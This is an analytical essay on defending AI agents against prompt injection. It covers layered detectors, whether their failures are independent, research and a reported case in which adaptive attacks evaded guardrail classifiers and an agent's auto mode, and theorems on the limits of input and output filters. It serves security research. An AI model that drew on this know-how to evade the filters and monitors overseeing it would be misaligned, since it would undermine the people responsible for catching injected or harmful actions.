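Anthropic has since released newer models. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did at least as well as Opus 5 on all its injection tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the safety report for two more models released in November.

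### Why a second layer may add less than it seems to

Anthropic argues that the probes and the action classifier fail independently, because one checks the data coming in and the other checks the actions going out. Suppose *p* is the success rate with no detector, *a* is the share of those successful attacks that the probes miss, and *b* is the share that the action classifier misses. If the failures really are independent, the rate that remains is

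residual = p × a × b

With *p* at 10% and both *a* and *b* at 20%, this gives 0.4%. But if the two layers miss exactly the same attacks, the second layer adds no protection and the residual is 2%. The true figure depends on how often the action classifier fails on attacks that got past the probes, and we can't infer that rate from its average performance on all attacks.

Having one layer check input and the other check output makes shared failures less likely. A phrasing that hides an instruction from the probes doesn't disguise a request to send private files to a stranger. The layers are more likely to fail together when the injection reads like ordinary information and the user's task requires the action. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of task tampering, for example, the agent pays the right customer with the right tool but refunds too much. Two detectors trained on similar collections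 of attacks could also both miss attacks that those collections lack.

Anthropic's browser tables give results only for both layers together, so they don't show how independent the layers are. If the probes had missed 30% of the successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8, as they did in coding, about 120 would have got through, and the action classifier would have had to stop all but one. It is equally possible that the probes work better in browsers than in code and stopped most of the attacks themselves. Separate results for each layer would settle this.

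### Attacks aimed at the detector

Attackers can also study the detector. Hackett and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial and open detectors in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* and found that attackers could evade them, in some cases every time. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks similarly got past several kinds of published defences.

A dispute from August 2026 suggests that auto mode can be bypassed too. Anthropic had hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) then reported an attack that succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

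Both results can be correct, because the commissioned test measured how auto mode does across a range of prepared scenarios, while wunderwuzzi, a security researcher, was looking for one attack that worked. The small sample makes the 60% to 80% imprecise, but even a few successes show that the true rate for a skilled attacker isn't zero. Like the commissioned test, the September browser test is limited because nobody revised its attacks after seeing how auto mode responded. wunderwuzzi advises running an agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, however well the classifier scores.

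A detector still has one advantage over a word list. An attacker who obtains the list knows which words to avoid, but a detector's weights don't contain such a list, so the attacker has to find inputs it misses by trial and error. This advantage shrinks if the attacker can run the detector privately, as anyone can with an open one.

### What cryptography implies about filters

Detectors will presumably improve, but for some models even much better ones could not stop every attack, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved this in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (ICLR 2026).

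The theorem starts with any program *G* that generates harmless prompts, as long as the prompts are varied enough. Stated informally, it says that there exist a language model *M′* and an attacking program *G′*, about as fast as *G*, with two properties:

- Prompts from *G′* make *M′* produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than *M′* can distinguish the prompts from *G′* from those of *G*.

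"Cannot distinguish" means that a fast filter, whatever rule it uses, blocks almost exactly the same share of prompts from both programs. Changing the threshold therefore doesn't help the filter separate attacks from harmless prompts. A filter that blocks 1% of the harmless prompts also blocks about 1% of the attacks, and one that blocks 90% of the attacks also blocks about 90% of the harmless prompts.

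The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* and *one-way functions* exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that a sender can seal quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers have worked with both ideas for decades. The result holds for any definition of "harmful", so it covers obeying an injection as well as answering a dangerous question.

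The theorem also requires the filter to be much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a large filter would make every request slower and more expensive. Their example is Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta with about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The harmless prompts also have to be varied, because otherwise a developer could list them all. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an application that accepts only ten fixed questions.

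### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that Claude or GPT is one. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They argue that an outside filter has no knowledge of the model's internals and should therefore work for every model, so one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee. They add that weaknesses that look artificial in theory have later appeared in practice. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had considered an unlikely special case.

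The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but it gives little indication of how many attacks a real filter will stop. It is consistent with the finding that probes removed 78% of successful attacks in a coding test. Real attackers also have to write injections that work on the models people use.

The theorem leaves room for two kinds of stronger detector. One is a filter with about as much computing power as the model. The 2025 version points out that a filter as capable as the model would itself need someone to make sure it behaved well. With injection, such a filter also reads the attacker's text and might obey it.

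The other is a detector with access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters that check only a model's inputs and outputs can't make it safe, and that outside auditors should therefore have access to the weights. Their theorem doesn't rule out probes on a model's internal state, because these can use the model's own interpretation of the text, but it doesn't show that such probes succeed.

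Two variants in the 2025 version cover more powerful filters, including ones with more computing power than the model, and rely on weaker or more familiar cryptographic assumptions. But they require a model built to cooperate with the attacker, by sharing a secret key in one case and publishing a key in the other. They matter to someone who distrusts the model's developer. In an ordinary injection, the attacker has no such help from the developer.

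Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check a model's output. It applies even to filters that run longer than the model, but assumes that harm is very hard to assess. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Many of the actions that worry companies are easy to recognise, such as sending a customer list to an unknown address, so the theorem is no argument against an action classifier that looks for such actions. A third result extends the limits, under additional assumptions, to filters that rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it.

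### Judging outputs by their meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that filtering a model's output by its meaning instead of its wording is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every possible output. A language model can write programs and follow complicated instructions, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can predict what every program will do.

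Undecidability applies to the set of all possible outputs, so it doesn't establish how often a filter would be wrong on the outputs that real agents produce. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit, and people still find it worth installing. A filter could also block whatever it can't assess, which would replace missed attacks with false positives. Glukhov and colleagues also argue that an attacker can sometimes assemble a forbidden result from outputs that are each permissible, which a filter that checks one output at a time can't detect. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, where engineers assume that some attacks will get through and limit what those attacks can reach.
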